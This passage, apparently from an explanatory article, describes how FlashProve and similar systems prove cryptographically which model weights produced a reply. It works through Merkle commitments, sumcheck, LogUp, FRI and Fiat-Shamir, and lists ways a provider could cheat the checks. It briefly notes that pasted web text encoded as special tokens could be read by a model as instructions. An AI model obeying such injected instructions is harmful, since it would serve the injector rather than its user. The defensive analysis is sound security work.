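Besides substituting tokens below the threshold, Song names other kinds of cheating that the system does not reliably catch. A provider could zero the prompt's internal values above an early layer, which Song estimates would save about 70% of the work of processing the prompt. The checks mark only about 4% of the computation as bad when this happens. Nobody has measured how this affects the quality of the replies. With long texts, a provider could also leave out earlier tokens that receive very little attention. At 32,768 tokens, a provider that knew exactly which tokens to drop could save 33% to 37% of the computation without exceeding the permitted rounding error, even when the system records an extra value to make this harder.

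Some of the theory is also unfinished. The faster version of the prover has no complete proof of zero knowledge, and the completeness theorem does not cover models that use certain newer kinds of attention. The largest model for which Song has proved a full reply has 4 billion parameters, and that test used six samples, far too few to meet the security targets.

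## Committing to the weights

Once the weights are integers, the provider can commit to them. It does this offline, once for each model version. The program encodes the weights with an error-correcting code, hashes the result into a tree, and outputs the top hash along with other data that clients need. According to Solberg, FlashProve uses a Reed-Solomon code and a Merkle tree built with the hash function BLAKE2b.

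### Encoding the weights

A Reed-Solomon code treats a list of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates the polynomial at more points than there are coefficients. For a model with two weights, 3 and 5, the polynomial is 3 + 5*X*. With all arithmetic done modulo 101, its values at *X* = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 8, 13, 18 and 23.

The encoding spreads each weight over the whole list. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so any other pair of weights gives a list that differs from this one in at least three of the four places. A check at one random place would therefore catch a changed weight at least 75% of the time. In an unencoded list of 400 billion weights, checking one at random would almost never find the one that changed. Each proof relies on this spreading when it tests the encoded weights.

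Any two of the four values determine the line and so reveal both weights. To prevent this, the provider can add a random coefficient, say 40. The polynomial becomes 3 + 5*X* + 40*X*², with the values 48, 72, 75 and 57. Someone who sees only the first value, 48, learns nothing about the weights, because for every possible pair of weights, exactly one random coefficient gives 48.

### A tree with four leaves

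A Merkle tree lets the provider publish one hash for the whole list and later reveal single values from it. The provider first hashes each value together with a salt, a long random number that it keeps secret:

*L*₁ = *H*(*s*₁, 48), *L*₂ = *H*(*s*₂, 72), *L*₃ = *H*(*s*₃, 75), *L*₄ = *H*(*s*₄, 57).

It then hashes these leaves in pairs, *A* = *H*(*L*₁, *L*₂) and *B* = *H*(*L*₃, *L*₄), and publishes the root, *H*(*A*, *B*).

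To open the third value, the provider sends 75, the salt *s*₃ and the hashes *L*₄ and *A*. The client computes *L*₃, combines it with *L*₄ to get *B*, combines *A* with *B*, and compares the result with the published root.

The root binds the provider to the four values. If the provider later claims that the third value was 76, the client computes a different *L*₃, a different *B* and a different root, unless the provider has found two inputs with the same hash.

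The salts hide the values that the provider hasn't opened. Without a salt, the client could hash all 101 possible values and see which one matches the *L*₄ it just received. Hiding the weights therefore takes salts to protect the unopened values and random coefficients so that the opened ones reveal nothing.

In a tree with 2²⁴ leaves, about 17 million, opening one value takes 24 hashes above the leaf. Patel (2026) proves in *Merkle Trees Minimize Verifier Complexity in the ROM* that commitments built only from a hash function cannot do much better, because the number of hashes must grow at least logarithmically with the length of the list.

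### Setup time and download size

For Maverick, the offline step takes about 39 minutes on one H100 GPU, which is only as much GPU time as proving about eleven batches of requests. The commitment has to cover all 400.7 billion parameters, because a future token might use any of the experts. The 4-bit weights take up 232 GB, according to 杨's *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (2026). The GPU has only 80 GB of memory, so the software keeps the weights in the host computer's memory and sends them to the GPU in segments.

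Pogorelec reports that each client downloads 6.5 MB once per commitment. That is about 1/36,000 the size of the weights but far larger than a single root. A BLAKE2b hash takes at most 64 bytes, so the download could hold about 100,000 of them. Pogorelec doesn't break the figure down. One reason to publish more than a root is to shorten proofs. Sable, for example, replaces the root of each tree with the 128 hashes seven levels below it, which shortens every path by seven hashes.

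### Why the commitment wears out

Each proof opens some of the encoded weights, and every proof made under the same commitment draws on the same encoded list. In the example, the first opening reveals nothing. Suppose a second proof opens the value 72. Writing *a* and *b* for the weights and *r* for the random coefficient, the client now has two equations modulo 101:

*a* + *b* + *r* = 48 and *a* + 2*b* + 4*r* = 72.

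Subtracting the second equation from four times the first removes *r* and leaves 3*a* + 2*b* = 19. This cuts the possible pairs of weights from 10,201 to 101. A third opening reveals both weights.

In general, with *k* weights and *m* random coefficients, any *m* opened values reveal nothing about the weights, each further value can give one equation about them, and *k* + *m* values reveal all of them. Song shows that any hash-based commitment has this kind of limit if its proofs publicly open the same encoded list. Adding fresh randomness to each proof doesn't help, because the verifier still has to read the original encoded values.

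FlashProve therefore limits how often a provider can use a commitment. Solberg puts the limit at 688,127 batches. With 24 requests in a batch, that makes

688,127 × 24 = 16,515,048 requests,

or about 16.5 million. A batch takes about 221 seconds, so one GPU would need 152 million seconds, or 4.8 years, to use up the commitment. A thousand GPUs would use it up in 42 hours.

The limit applies to batches, so a provider that sends them half empty wastes part of the commitment. The lifetimes below follow from the proving speeds Razzaq gives for three batch sizes. They assume requests of 1,024 tokens and the same limit for every batch size.

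| Requests per batch | Time per batch | Requests per commitment | Lifetime with one GPU | Lifetime with 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 seconds | 0.69 million | 1.3 years | 11 hours |
| 24 | 221 seconds | 16.5 million | 4.8 years | 42 hours |
| 64 | 531 seconds | 44.0 million | 11.6 years | 4.2 days |

Batches of 64 are unreliable on GPUs with 80 GB of memory, so 24 is the realistic choice on an H100. A provider with a million requests a day would use up a commitment in about 16 days if it proved all of them in full batches, and in about four and a half years if it proved 1%.

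A used-up commitment is easy to replace. The provider encodes the same weights with fresh randomness, which takes another 39 minutes on one GPU, and clients download another 6.5 MB. The more serious problem is that the new commitment looks unrelated to the old one, so clients can't tell whether the weights are the same. An evaluator who tested the model under the old commitment has no cryptographic evidence that the results still apply. In principle, the provider could solve this with a zero-knowledge proof that both commitments contain the same weights.

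### Three ways to commit

Sable avoids the limit by not hiding anything. Its commitment is a Merkle root without secret randomness. For an open model, anyone can download the weights, run the published conversion program and recompute the root.

Recomputing the commitment also confirms that the weights are well formed. A commitment binds the provider to a list of numbers, but some could be far outside the permitted range, chosen to make sums wrap around the prime. Sable's soundness theorem assumes that every weight lies between −127 and 127. Anyone can check this if the weights are open. For closed weights, Solberg suggests that the provider publish a separate range proof once per release.

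Solberg's estimate that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model comes from counting the values that they open. Sable encodes each column of 2²³ weights as 2²⁴ values, any half of which determine the whole column. Each proof opens 153 random groups of four values. After *T* proofs, a client who keeps them all has an expected share of

1 − *e*^(−153*T*/2²²)

of the values, which is 3.6% after 1,000 proofs, 31% after 10,000 and half after about 19,000. At Sable's speed of 92.5 seconds for a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model, one GPU would make that many proofs in about three weeks. Storing them would take less than 3 TB, and clients could pool the proofs they had received.

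FlashProve-Next tries to keep the weights secret without limiting how long a commitment can be used. Song's design also encodes the weights with a Reed-Solomon code and hashes the result into a salted tree, but the client learns only which positions each proof checks, not the values there. Those values are secret inputs to the proof, which shows that they match the tree. Fresh randomness in every proof protects them, so one commitment can support any number of proofs.

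This adds to the provider's computation and storage. Each proof must include the hashing of 123 opened columns and their paths through the tree. The provider must also publish a setup proof, which shows, among other things, that the encoding is correct and that every weight is valid in the stated number format. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, making the setup proof took about an hour on a consumer GPU, and checking it took a minute on a CPU. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model of Maverick's size would need about four weeks on the same GPU. The encoded weights take 64 bytes per parameter, including data for the rounding checks. For Maverick, that would be about 26 TB, over a hundred times the size of the 4-bit weights.

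| | Sable | FlashProve | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the weights | No | Yes, within the limit | Yes |
| Anyone can recompute it from public weights | Yes | Only with the provider's randomness | Only with the provider's randomness |
| Lifetime | Unlimited for open weights | 688,127 batches | Unlimited |
| Measured setup | None needed beyond computing the root | 39 minutes on an H100 for 400.7 billion parameters | About an hour on a consumer GPU for 0.6 billion parameters |

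Song mentions that the provider could also get an unlimited lifetime by using a commitment that it can re-randomize algebraically. The best-known commitments of this kind use elliptic curves, so the provider would give up the quantum resistance of a hash-based design.

For an open model, the plain root is the best choice because it is simple, lasts indefinitely and needs no trust in the provider's setup. For a closed model of Maverick's size, FlashProve's limited commitment looks more practical today because it takes little time to renew. FlashProve-Next would be more attractive if one commitment had to stay valid for years under heavy use, but its secrecy is less certain until its faster prover has a complete proof of zero knowledge.

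### Updates and old commitments

Any change to the weights makes the commitment invalid for the new model, as 杨 points out. In the example, changing the weight 5 to 6 while keeping the random coefficient changes the encoded values from 48, 72, 75 and 57 to 49, 74, 78 and 61. All four leaves and the root change as a result. A client can't tell from this whether the provider corrected a small fault or replaced the whole model.

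Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular purpose, has the same effect. If a provider hosts 100 fine-tuned versions of a model like Maverick, committing to all of them from scratch takes about 65 hours of GPU time, and each version has its own 6.5 MB download and its own limit.

A commitment that covers only the weights stays the same when the provider changes the system prompt. FlashProve-Next's published identifier also covers hidden prompts and the sampling key, so it changes whenever they do. The provider can then reuse the part that covers the weights, although Song's current version still has to repeat the whole setup proof. The integer model's lookup tables and rounding constants can also change when the weights don't, so Sable publishes a second hash that covers everything in the integer model except the weights.

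A client with a stale commitment will reject honest proofs made with the updated model. If the verifier reports only a rejection, the client can't distinguish this from substituted weights or an altered reply. Sable's verifier first compares the commitment named in the statement with a published registry, so it detects a mismatch before the slower checks begin. A provider that has announced a new model can also keep serving the old one, and its proofs will still pass for a client that holds the old commitment. To detect this, the client needs a current list of commitments that shows when each one applies.

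Exhaustion is harder to notice. Opening too many values reveals the weights, but the provider is still bound to them, so proofs beyond the limit could still be sound and pass the same checks. A client sees only its own proofs, so it can't count the total. The provider has to keep count across all GPUs that use the commitment, and it has a strong reason to do so because its own weights are at risk. When it replaces the commitment in time, clients see a new value and download another 6.5 MB, as they do after a change of model.

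## Producing a proof for a reply

Once the commitment is public, the provider can answer requests as usual and make the proofs later. The prover works on a batch of stored requests, 24 in the main benchmark. For each request, it needs the text of the window, up to 1,024 tokens. The default check also requires the one token that should come next.

### Rerunning the text

孙 (2026) outlines the procedure in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese news report that draws on Anthropic's technical report. The prover reruns each window through the integer model and records the intermediate results of the matrix products, the rounding and the non-linear steps. The proof must then show that every entry in this record follows from earlier entries and the committed weights, and that the record ends with the claimed token.

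Rerunning a text is much faster than writing it, because a GPU can process all 1,024 positions of an existing text in a single pass. Providers already process prompts this way, which they call prefill. One pass is also enough for the whole-reply check. In a test that 孙 reports, checking every token of the reply made no measurable difference to the proving time.

The provider only has to store the text, because the integer model gives the same results every time. At four bytes per token, a full window takes up 4 KB. FlashProve-Next has to save intermediate values while the model is serving the request, since a floating-point rerun might not reproduce them.

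The model has 16.15 billion active parameters, so one window requires about 16.5 trillion multiplications by weights. To keep the record smaller, proof systems for language models usually record only the inputs and outputs of each matrix product. Even so, Solberg puts Sable's record for a 16,384-token text and a 32-billion-parameter model at about 600 billion numbers, or 2.4 TB at four bytes each. Sable holds at most one layer of this record at a time and recomputes values that it would otherwise have to store. FlashProve also splits the layers and the record into segments.

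### Turning the record into equations

The prover expresses each step as an equation modulo the prime

*p* = 2⁶⁴ − 2³² + 1,

which is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 form the Goldilocks field, in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except zero. A negative number such as −20 becomes *p* − 20.

This prime suits a GPU. Each number fits into a 64-bit word. Dividing 2⁶⁴ by *p* leaves the small remainder 2³² − 1, so the program can reduce a long product with a few shifts and additions instead of a division. *p* − 1 is also divisible by 2³², which allows fast Reed-Solomon encoding of lists with up to about 4.3 billion values.

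In the rounding example from earlier, the equation is 547 = 8 × 68 + 3. The record for a batch contains a vast number of such equations, but the prover can combine them. Let *e*₁, *e*₂, *e*₃ and so on be the differences between the two sides of each equation, which are all zero in an honest record. Once the record is fixed, the prover receives a random number γ and shows that

*e*₁ + γ*e*₂ + γ²*e*₃ + … = 0.

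If any difference is nonzero, the left side is a nonzero polynomial in γ. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, so with a million equations, fewer than a million of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values of γ would let a false record pass.

The prover commits to the record before it receives any challenge, because if it knew γ in advance, it could choose errors that cancel. It encodes the record with a Reed-Solomon code and hashes the result into a Merkle tree, as the provider did with the weights. Each proof uses a new record, so this commitment doesn't degrade with reuse as the commitment to the weights does.

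### Checking a matrix product

Most of the model's arithmetic consists of matrix products, and a random challenge can check one with far less work than repeating it. Take *A* with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* with the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that their product *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks the random vector *r* = (3, 5) and multiplies it by both sides:

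- *Br* = (5 × 3 + 6 × 5, 7 × 3 + 8 × 5) = (45, 61), so *A*(*Br*) = (45 + 2 × 61, 3 × 45 + 4 × 61) = (167, 379).
- *Cr* = (19 × 3 + 22 × 5, 43 × 3 + 50 × 5) = (167, 379).

The results agree. If the prover changes the last entry of *C* from 50 to 51, the second number of *Cr* becomes 43 × 3 + 51 × 5 = 384, and the check fails.

This method, Freivalds' algorithm, replaces the product of two matrices with three products of a matrix and a vector. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

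If the entries of *r* are random numbers from the Goldilocks field, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*, or about 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰. The bound holds because, for any wrong entry of *C*, exactly one value of the matching entry of *r* makes the errors in that row cancel, whatever the other entries of *r* are. In the example, 51 would pass only if the second entry of *r* were 0.

A prover that knew *r* = (3, 5) beforehand could cheat by claiming (48, 47) as the second row of *C*, since 48 × 3 + 47 × 5 is also 379.

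FlashProve's verifier has neither the weights nor the record, so it can't carry out this check directly and needs a protocol that works on committed matrices. Solberg describes FlashProve's field, code, hash function and use of proximity tests, but doesn't name its protocol for matrix products. Readers who need to know it can look in the specification in the repository. Sable uses a protocol called sumcheck, which shows how such a check can work without the matrices.

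Sumcheck starts by reducing the matrix equation to one about a single number. The verifier picks a second random vector, say *s* = (2, 7), and multiplies from the left:

2 × 167 + 7 × 379 = 2,987.

If *C* is correct, this number is also the sum of the products of the entries of *sA* = (23, 32) and *Br* = (45, 61), and indeed 23 × 45 + 32 × 61 = 2,987. To prove this sum, the prover draws a straight line through each pair of entries. The line *u*(*X*) = 23 + 9*X* has the value 23 at 0 and 32 at 1, and *v*(*X*) = 45 + 16*X* has the values 45 and 61. The prover sends their product,

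*g*(*X*) = 1,035 + 773*X* + 144*X*².

The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 2,987 and picks a random point, say 10, where *g*(10) = 23,165. The prover must then show that *u*(10) = 113 and *v*(10) = 205, whose product is 23,165. Each value is a weighted sum of one matrix's entries, with weights the verifier knows, and the prover can prove it against the commitment to that matrix.

A prover that claimed 2,988 instead would have to send a different quadratic. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a false claim passes with probability at most 2/*p*. With longer vectors, each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. The probability of error is then at most 24/*p*, or about 2⁻⁵⁹.

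### Table lookups

Besides the rounding equation, the prover must show that the remainder is in a table of the eight permitted values from −4 to 3, because the equation also holds for wrongly rounded results, such as 547 = 8 × 67 + 11. Softmax and the other non-linear steps need table lookups too.

Sable and FlashProve-Next both use a method called LogUp for this. Solberg doesn't say how FlashProve proves its lookups.

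In LogUp, the prover counts how often it used each table entry. Suppose that three rounding steps have the remainders 3, −1 and 3. The prover commits to them and to the counts, which are two for the entry 3, one for the entry −1 and zero for the rest. It then receives a random number λ and proves that

1/(λ − 3) + 1/(λ + 1) + 1/(λ − 3) = 2/(λ − 3) + 1/(λ + 1).

The left side has one fraction for each recorded remainder, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by its count. If the prover uses the remainder 11, which isn't in the table, the left side contains 1/(λ − 11), and no choice of counts can produce that fraction on the right. The two sides can then agree by chance for only a few values of λ, at most the number of lookups plus the size of the table.

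For a table with inputs and outputs, another random number combines each pair into one value. The softmax table from earlier contains the pair (4, 377). With the random number 10, the pair becomes 4 + 10 × 377 = 3,774, while a false pair (4, 400) becomes 4,004. Solberg's analysis shows that reusing the powers of one random number for an entry with *k* parts reduces security by log₂ *k* bits, so Sable draws a separate random number for each part.

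A small field also limits how many lookups LogUp can safely count at once. LogUp works modulo a prime p, so a forbidden value that appears exactly p times drops out of the equation. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, but a 16,384-token text needs about 700 billion lookups, so Sable splits them into chunks of at most 2³⁰ and counts each chunk separately. With the Goldilocks prime, a single count would cover all 700 billion.

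The prover can also use lookups to prove which token has the highest score. If "blue" scores 10, "clear" 9 and "grey" 8, the prover can subtract each score from 10 and show that the differences 0, 1 and 2 are in a table of small non-negative numbers. If it falsely claims that "clear" has the highest score, the difference for "blue" is −1, which in the Goldilocks field is the very large number *p* − 1 and isn't in the table.

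### Testing the committed lists

All these checks assume that the lists behind the Merkle roots are Reed-Solomon codewords, meaning the values of a polynomial with a limited number of coefficients, but a dishonest prover could commit to any list. The verifier can't read the whole list, and a single opened value doesn't show whether the list is a codeword, because some polynomial passes through any given value. A proximity test solves this by making the prover shrink the polynomial in steps that the verifier can check at random places.

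Solberg mentions zero-knowledge proximity tests in FlashProve without identifying them. FRI, a widely used test of this kind, shows the idea. The earlier example of a commitment used the polynomial *f*(*X*) = 3 + 5*X* + 40*X*² modulo 101. Separating the even and odd powers and writing *Y* for *X*² gives 3 + 40*Y* and 5. The prover receives a random number, say 2, and adds that multiple of the odd part to the even part. The result is a shorter polynomial,

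*g*(*Y*) = (3 + 40*Y*) + 2 × 5 = 13 + 40*Y*.

The prover also commits to the values of *g*. To check the step, the verifier opens *f* at 1 and −1 and gets 48 and 38. Half their sum is 43, the even part, and half their difference is 5, the odd part. The verifier then computes 43 + 2 × 5 = 53 and checks that the prover committed to the same value for *g*(1). Further rounds shorten the polynomial until a single number is left.

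For nearly every choice of the random number, a list that is far from all codewords stays far from them when the prover shrinks it. To end with a valid result, a dishonest prover must therefore break the relation between successive lists at many places. If a share δ of the starting places leads to such a break, one random query misses it with probability 1 − δ. Since the queries are independent, *q* of them all miss with probability

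(1 − δ)^*q*.

Each additional query multiplies the risk by the same factor.

| Share of bad places | All 10 queries miss | All 100 queries miss | Queries needed for 2⁻¹²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 1 in 38,000 | 843 |
| 25% | 5.6% | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 309 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 128 |

The test can miss some small errors and still bind the prover to one record. If the encoded list has twice as many values as the polynomial has coefficients, any two codewords differ in more than half of the places, so a list with fewer than 25% wrong values is closest to exactly one codeword. The test only needs to reject lists with at least 25% wrong values, which takes 309 queries by this simple calculation. Making the list four times as long as the polynomial raises the tolerable share of errors to 37.5% and lowers the number of queries to 189, but the prover has more values to compute and hash. Song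 uses the same arithmetic in FlashProve-Next's setup proof, where 206 queries have at most a 0.7²⁰⁶ chance, or about 2⁻¹⁰⁶, of missing a list that is at least 30% wrong.

### Hiding the record

The proof described so far would leak information. In the sumcheck example, the verifier learns *g*(*X*) and the values 113 and 205, which all depend on the weights and the record. A client that collected enough such numbers could work out the weights, as with Sable's proofs.

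To prevent such leaks, a prover can add random numbers, called masks, to everything it sends. Before the sumcheck, for example, it commits to a random quadratic such as *h*(*X*) = 12 + 30*X* + 5*X*² and states that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 59. It then receives a random number, say 4, and sends

4*g*(*X*) + *h*(*X*) = 4,152 + 3,122*X* + 581*X*²

instead of *g*(*X*). The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 4 × 2,987 + 59 = 12,007. The check still catches a false sum, because the prover had to fix *h* before it knew the factor 4. But the verifier no longer learns *g*. When the coefficients of *h* are random numbers from the whole field, the masked quadratic is equally likely to be any quadratic with the right sum. A simulator without the weights can simply pick one at random, which is what the definition of zero knowledge requires.

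The number 2,987 and the final values 113 and 205 need separate masks. The random coefficients described for the weights also mask the opened values of the record. In the proximity test, the prover can add a random codeword before the first step.

Masks protect the weights only if the prover never uses the same one twice. If it reuses *h* in a second run for the same *g* and receives the number 6, the client can subtract the first masked quadratic from the second to get 2*g*(*X*), which reveals *g*. Verification wouldn't catch this mistake, because both proofs are valid. The provider should therefore care about the quality of the prover program, which the Lean proofs don't cover.

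### Replacing the verifier's questions with hashes

In the protocol so far, the prover sends long lists, and the verifier reads them at a few places and replies with random numbers. Cryptographers call this an interactive oracle proof. In this form, the provider would have to answer every client's questions live. As Razzaq notes, FlashProve uses hash functions to turn the exchange into a proof that the provider can send as a file.

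This takes two changes. The prover sends the Merkle root of each list in place of the list, and later opens only the values that the verifier would have read. It also computes the challenges itself by hashing the public statement *x* and everything it has sent so far:

challenge 1 = *H*(*x*, root 1), challenge 2 = *H*(*x*, root 1, root 2),

and so on. This is called the Fiat-Shamir transformation. The prover can't know the first challenge before it has fixed the first root, since changing anything in the record changes the root and therefore the challenge. The verifier recomputes the hashes to confirm that the prover used the right challenges.

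As in FlashProve-Next's spot checks, a cheat can now keep changing its commitment until it gets a lucky challenge, and the error bounds above are too weak to prevent this. With an error of 2⁻⁵⁹, a cheat would need about 2⁵⁹ attempts to succeed, and 700 billion lookups over the Goldilocks field would give it a chance of about one in 26 million per attempt.

孙 reports that the tests aimed for 128-bit security. To reach this level, a proof system can draw its challenges from a larger field, whose elements consist of several Goldilocks numbers, much as a complex number consists of two real ones. If the elements are pairs, the sumcheck error falls from 24/*p* to 24/*p*², or about 2⁻¹²³. If they are triples, it falls to about 2⁻¹⁸⁷. FlashProve-Next uses triples, but Solberg doesn't give the size of FlashProve's challenges. Sable also requires the prover to solve a puzzle for each attempt before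 it learns which places to open. The puzzle takes about 2³⁰ hashes, which adds 30 bits of security to the queries.

The finished proof consists of the Merkle roots, the prover's masked messages, and the opened values with their paths through the trees. It is about 19 MB per request.

### Proving only the experts that ran

Several design choices make this procedure practical for a model as large as Maverick. The most important is that FlashProve proves only the work of the active parameters, which are about 4% of the total. According to 孙, each mixture-of-experts layer in Maverick has 128 experts plus a shared expert. A router selects one of the 128 for each token, while the shared expert processes every token. FlashProve records only the computation of the experts that ran. Proving the multiplications for all experts would take about 25 times as much arithmetic.

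The proof must also show that the router chose correctly. Otherwise, a provider could send every token to any expert it chose, and each matrix product would still be correct. 孙 says that FlashProve checks the choice but doesn't describe the equations. The router computes a score for each expert. In principle, the prover must first show that the selected expert has the highest score, which it can do in the same way as for the highest-scoring token, and then show that the next matrix product used that expert's weights.

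The choice stays hidden from the client, as do the weights and the intermediate values. The architecture is public, so the client knows that a layer has 128 experts but not which one processed a given token. This makes the second step harder, because the proof can't reveal the selected expert's place in the commitment. Song solves a similar problem in FlashProve-Next by treating the position of each weight matrix as a secret number. The prover looks up this number in a committed table of every matrix's location and uses LogUp to prove that the lookup was correct.

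The prover does less arithmetic, but it still has to read nearly all the weights. If the router spreads the 1,024 tokens of a window evenly at random, each expert in a layer gets eight tokens on average, and the chance that a particular expert gets none is about one in 3,000.

### Proving in batches after the reply

The provider makes the proof after it replies, and can do so on separate hardware. The client can therefore read the reply without waiting for the proof, but can only find out later if something was wrong with the reply. Proving afterwards also lets the prover batch requests.

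A single request takes 59 seconds and a batch of 24 takes 221, so each additional request adds about seven seconds to a fixed time of about 52 seconds. At that rate, a batch of 64 would take 503 seconds, not far below the actual 531. With 24 requests, the fixed time is down to about two seconds per request, so larger batches save little more.

Much of the fixed work probably comes from the weights. 孙 reports that all requests in a batch share the queries to the weight commitment, and that the GPU runs some of the other steps for different requests at the same time. The provider keeps about 2.15 GB of files from the offline step, which is less than 1% of the size of the weights and too small to contain the encoded weights. The prover therefore presumably has to recompute the encoded values it opens. Doing this once for 24 requests takes much less work than doing it 24 times.

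The limit on a commitment is measured in batches rather than requests because the requests in a batch share the same queries. Each batch opens one set of encoded weights, whether it contains one request or 24.

To share queries safely, the prover must fix the records of all requests in the batch before it learns which places to open. It can then merge the claims about the weights. Suppose one request leads to the claim that a weighted sum of the weights is 113, and another to the claim that a different weighted sum is 98. With a random number γ, the prover can replace both claims with the single claim that the first sum plus γ times the second is 113 + 98γ. If either original claim is false, the merged claim is true for at most one value of γ. FlashProve-Next merges its claims about weights this way.

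### Streaming the weights, and the hardware this takes

As in the offline step, the prover streams the weights from main memory through one GPU in segments. According to Pogorelec, each segment is the size of a layer. The GPU processes a segment for the whole batch before it loads the next. Holding all 232 GB of weights in GPU memory would require at least three GPUs with 80 GB each.

An H100's connection to main memory carries at most about 64 GB per second, so one pass over the weights takes at least 3.6 seconds. The prover needs more than one pass because it can't compute its answers until it has committed to the record and received the challenges. Sable, for example, makes two passes. Even so, a few passes add little to a batch that takes 221 seconds.

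The benchmark ran on 24 CPU cores and one H100 with 80 GB of memory. Razzaq and Pogorelec say it needed about 290 GB of main memory, while Solberg says about 260 GB. Either way, the weights take up most of it. Sable needs up to 188 GB for models with about a twelfth as many parameters, though it also handles texts 16 times as long.

A provider can therefore try FlashProve on one well-equipped server. It can prove more requests by adding servers that each work on their own batches.

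## Checking a proof and what must still be trusted

Anyone with an ordinary CPU can check a FlashProve proof in about 20 seconds. The result can be trusted only if the client supplies the right commitment and text, so most of the client's work comes before running the verifier.

### The client's steps

1. Obtain the commitment from a source that the client trusts.
2. Fetch the proof for the request, which may arrive well after the reply.
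3. Rebuild the public statement from the commitment, the client's own prompt and the reply it received.
4. Run the verifier on the statement and the proof.

The client should get the commitment from someone other than the party it wants to check. In Solberg's threat model for Sable, a registry publishes the commitment together with the model, and the server never supplies it. A provider that hands out its own commitments could give evaluators a commitment to the full model and customers a commitment to a smaller one, and every proof would pass. Clients can detect this by comparing their commitments, and a public list that shows everyone the same entries makes this easy.

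Rebuilding the statement takes care because the proof is about token numbers and the client usually sees only text. Suppose the vocabulary contains the pieces "un", "believ", "able" and "unbeliev". The model may write "unbelievable" as un + believ + able, while the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, splits the finished word into unbeliev + able. The verifier then receives a different window and rejects an honest proof. The provider can prevent this by sending the reply's token numbers, and the client then checks that they spell the text it received.

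The client should tokenize the prompt itself, as Solberg requires for Sable. Chat models use special tokens to mark where the instructions end and the user's message begins. If a user pasted in a web page and the provider encoded part of it as these tokens, the text could look the same on the screen, but the model might read it as instructions. Song's FlashProve-Next prevents this by tokenizing each part of the conversation separately and allowing special tokens only in the parts reserved for them.

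### What a rejection can mean

If the verifier rejects a proof, the client can ask the provider for the exact tokens it used and run the verifier again on those. If the proof now passes, the proof is valid and the two texts differ. Comparing them token by token usually shows why:

- The same word split differently points to a tokenization mismatch.
- Extra tokens before the prompt point to a hidden system prompt.
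- Changed words suggest that someone altered the text between the provider and the client.

If the proof fails on the provider's version too, the cause may be a damaged download, an outdated commitment, different software versions, a bug in the prover or an attempted forgery. The client can rule out most of the harmless causes by comparing file hashes, commitments and version numbers before asking for a new proof.

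Numerical differences in an honest provider's computation will more often lead to a missing proof than to a rejected one, because the provider can find out that no valid proof exists before it sends anything. A dishonest provider that has substituted a model can also see that the check would fail, withhold the proof, and blame rounding.

Suppose an honest provider can't prove 6.8% of its replies. A dishonest one uses a cheaper model for 5% of its replies, and the check fails for 30% of those, which raises its overall failure rate to 8.0%. A client would need about 4,200 replies before the difference reached three standard deviations. If the provider serves the integer model, rounding can't explain a failed proof, so even a few unexplained failures are suspicious.

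Clients therefore need a rule for missing proofs as well as rejected ones. Solberg discusses a related problem in Sable, where the server could refuse requests until the client's random number produces a sampled reply that the operator prefers. Clients can count the refusals, or reveal the number only once the server is obliged to answer.

### Two verifiers

According to Pogorelec, the FlashProve team stated and proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean. The team also proved that the Lean verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers.

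Soundness protects the client and holds against every prover that can't break the cryptography, so a bug in the GPU code can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement. Completeness and zero knowledge protect the provider, but the Lean proofs don't cover the prover program, and a bug in it could still leak the weights or stop honest proofs from passing.

The C++ verifier, which most clients will run, has no formal proof either. The main evidence that it is correct is that it agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof. The strength of this evidence depends on the tests. Honest proofs can't reveal a missing check, the most dangerous bug in a verifier, because they pass with or without the check.

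Sable had a bug of this kind during development. One of its rounding rules didn't bound its input, and a random search found wrong values that still satisfied the equations modulo the prime. A cheating prover could have used these values, but they would never have appeared in an honest proof. Solberg added the bound and a test for it. Sable's tests also corrupt each message of a proof in turn, try proofs made with other weights, and include forgeries aimed at particular checks. Pogorelec doesn't say how many test proofs Anthropic used or whether they included forgeries.

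For an important proof, such as one used as evidence in a dispute, the client can also run the Lean verifier. If it accepts the proof too, a bug in the C++ verifier can't be the reason the proof passed, but the client must still trust Lean's compiler to compile the verifier correctly.

The C++ verifier also carries an ordinary security risk, because it reads a large file from a party the client doesn't trust. An attacker could try to exploit a memory error in the verifier to take over the client's computer. Sable's verifier checks every length and number before using it, to guard against malformed input. Song wrote a verifier for FlashProve-Next in Rust, with the language's unsafe features disabled. FlashProve clients can limit the damage from an attack by running the verifier in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer.

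### Why someone has to read the Lean statements

According to 杨, Claude did most of the work on FlashProve, including much of the coding, testing, writing and code review. Nearly 400 MB of the repository, or 95.2%, is Lean. At 50 characters per line, that is about eight million lines, far too many to review by hand.

Reviewers don't have to read the proofs, because Lean's kernel checks every step regardless of who wrote it. But the kernel can't check whether a theorem means what its authors intended. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* makes this distinction and advises readers to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. It recommends checking them with comparator, a tool that tests whether a proof proves a separately written statement.

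Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, shows how easily a statement can be wrong. It gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. Lean accepts the definition, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

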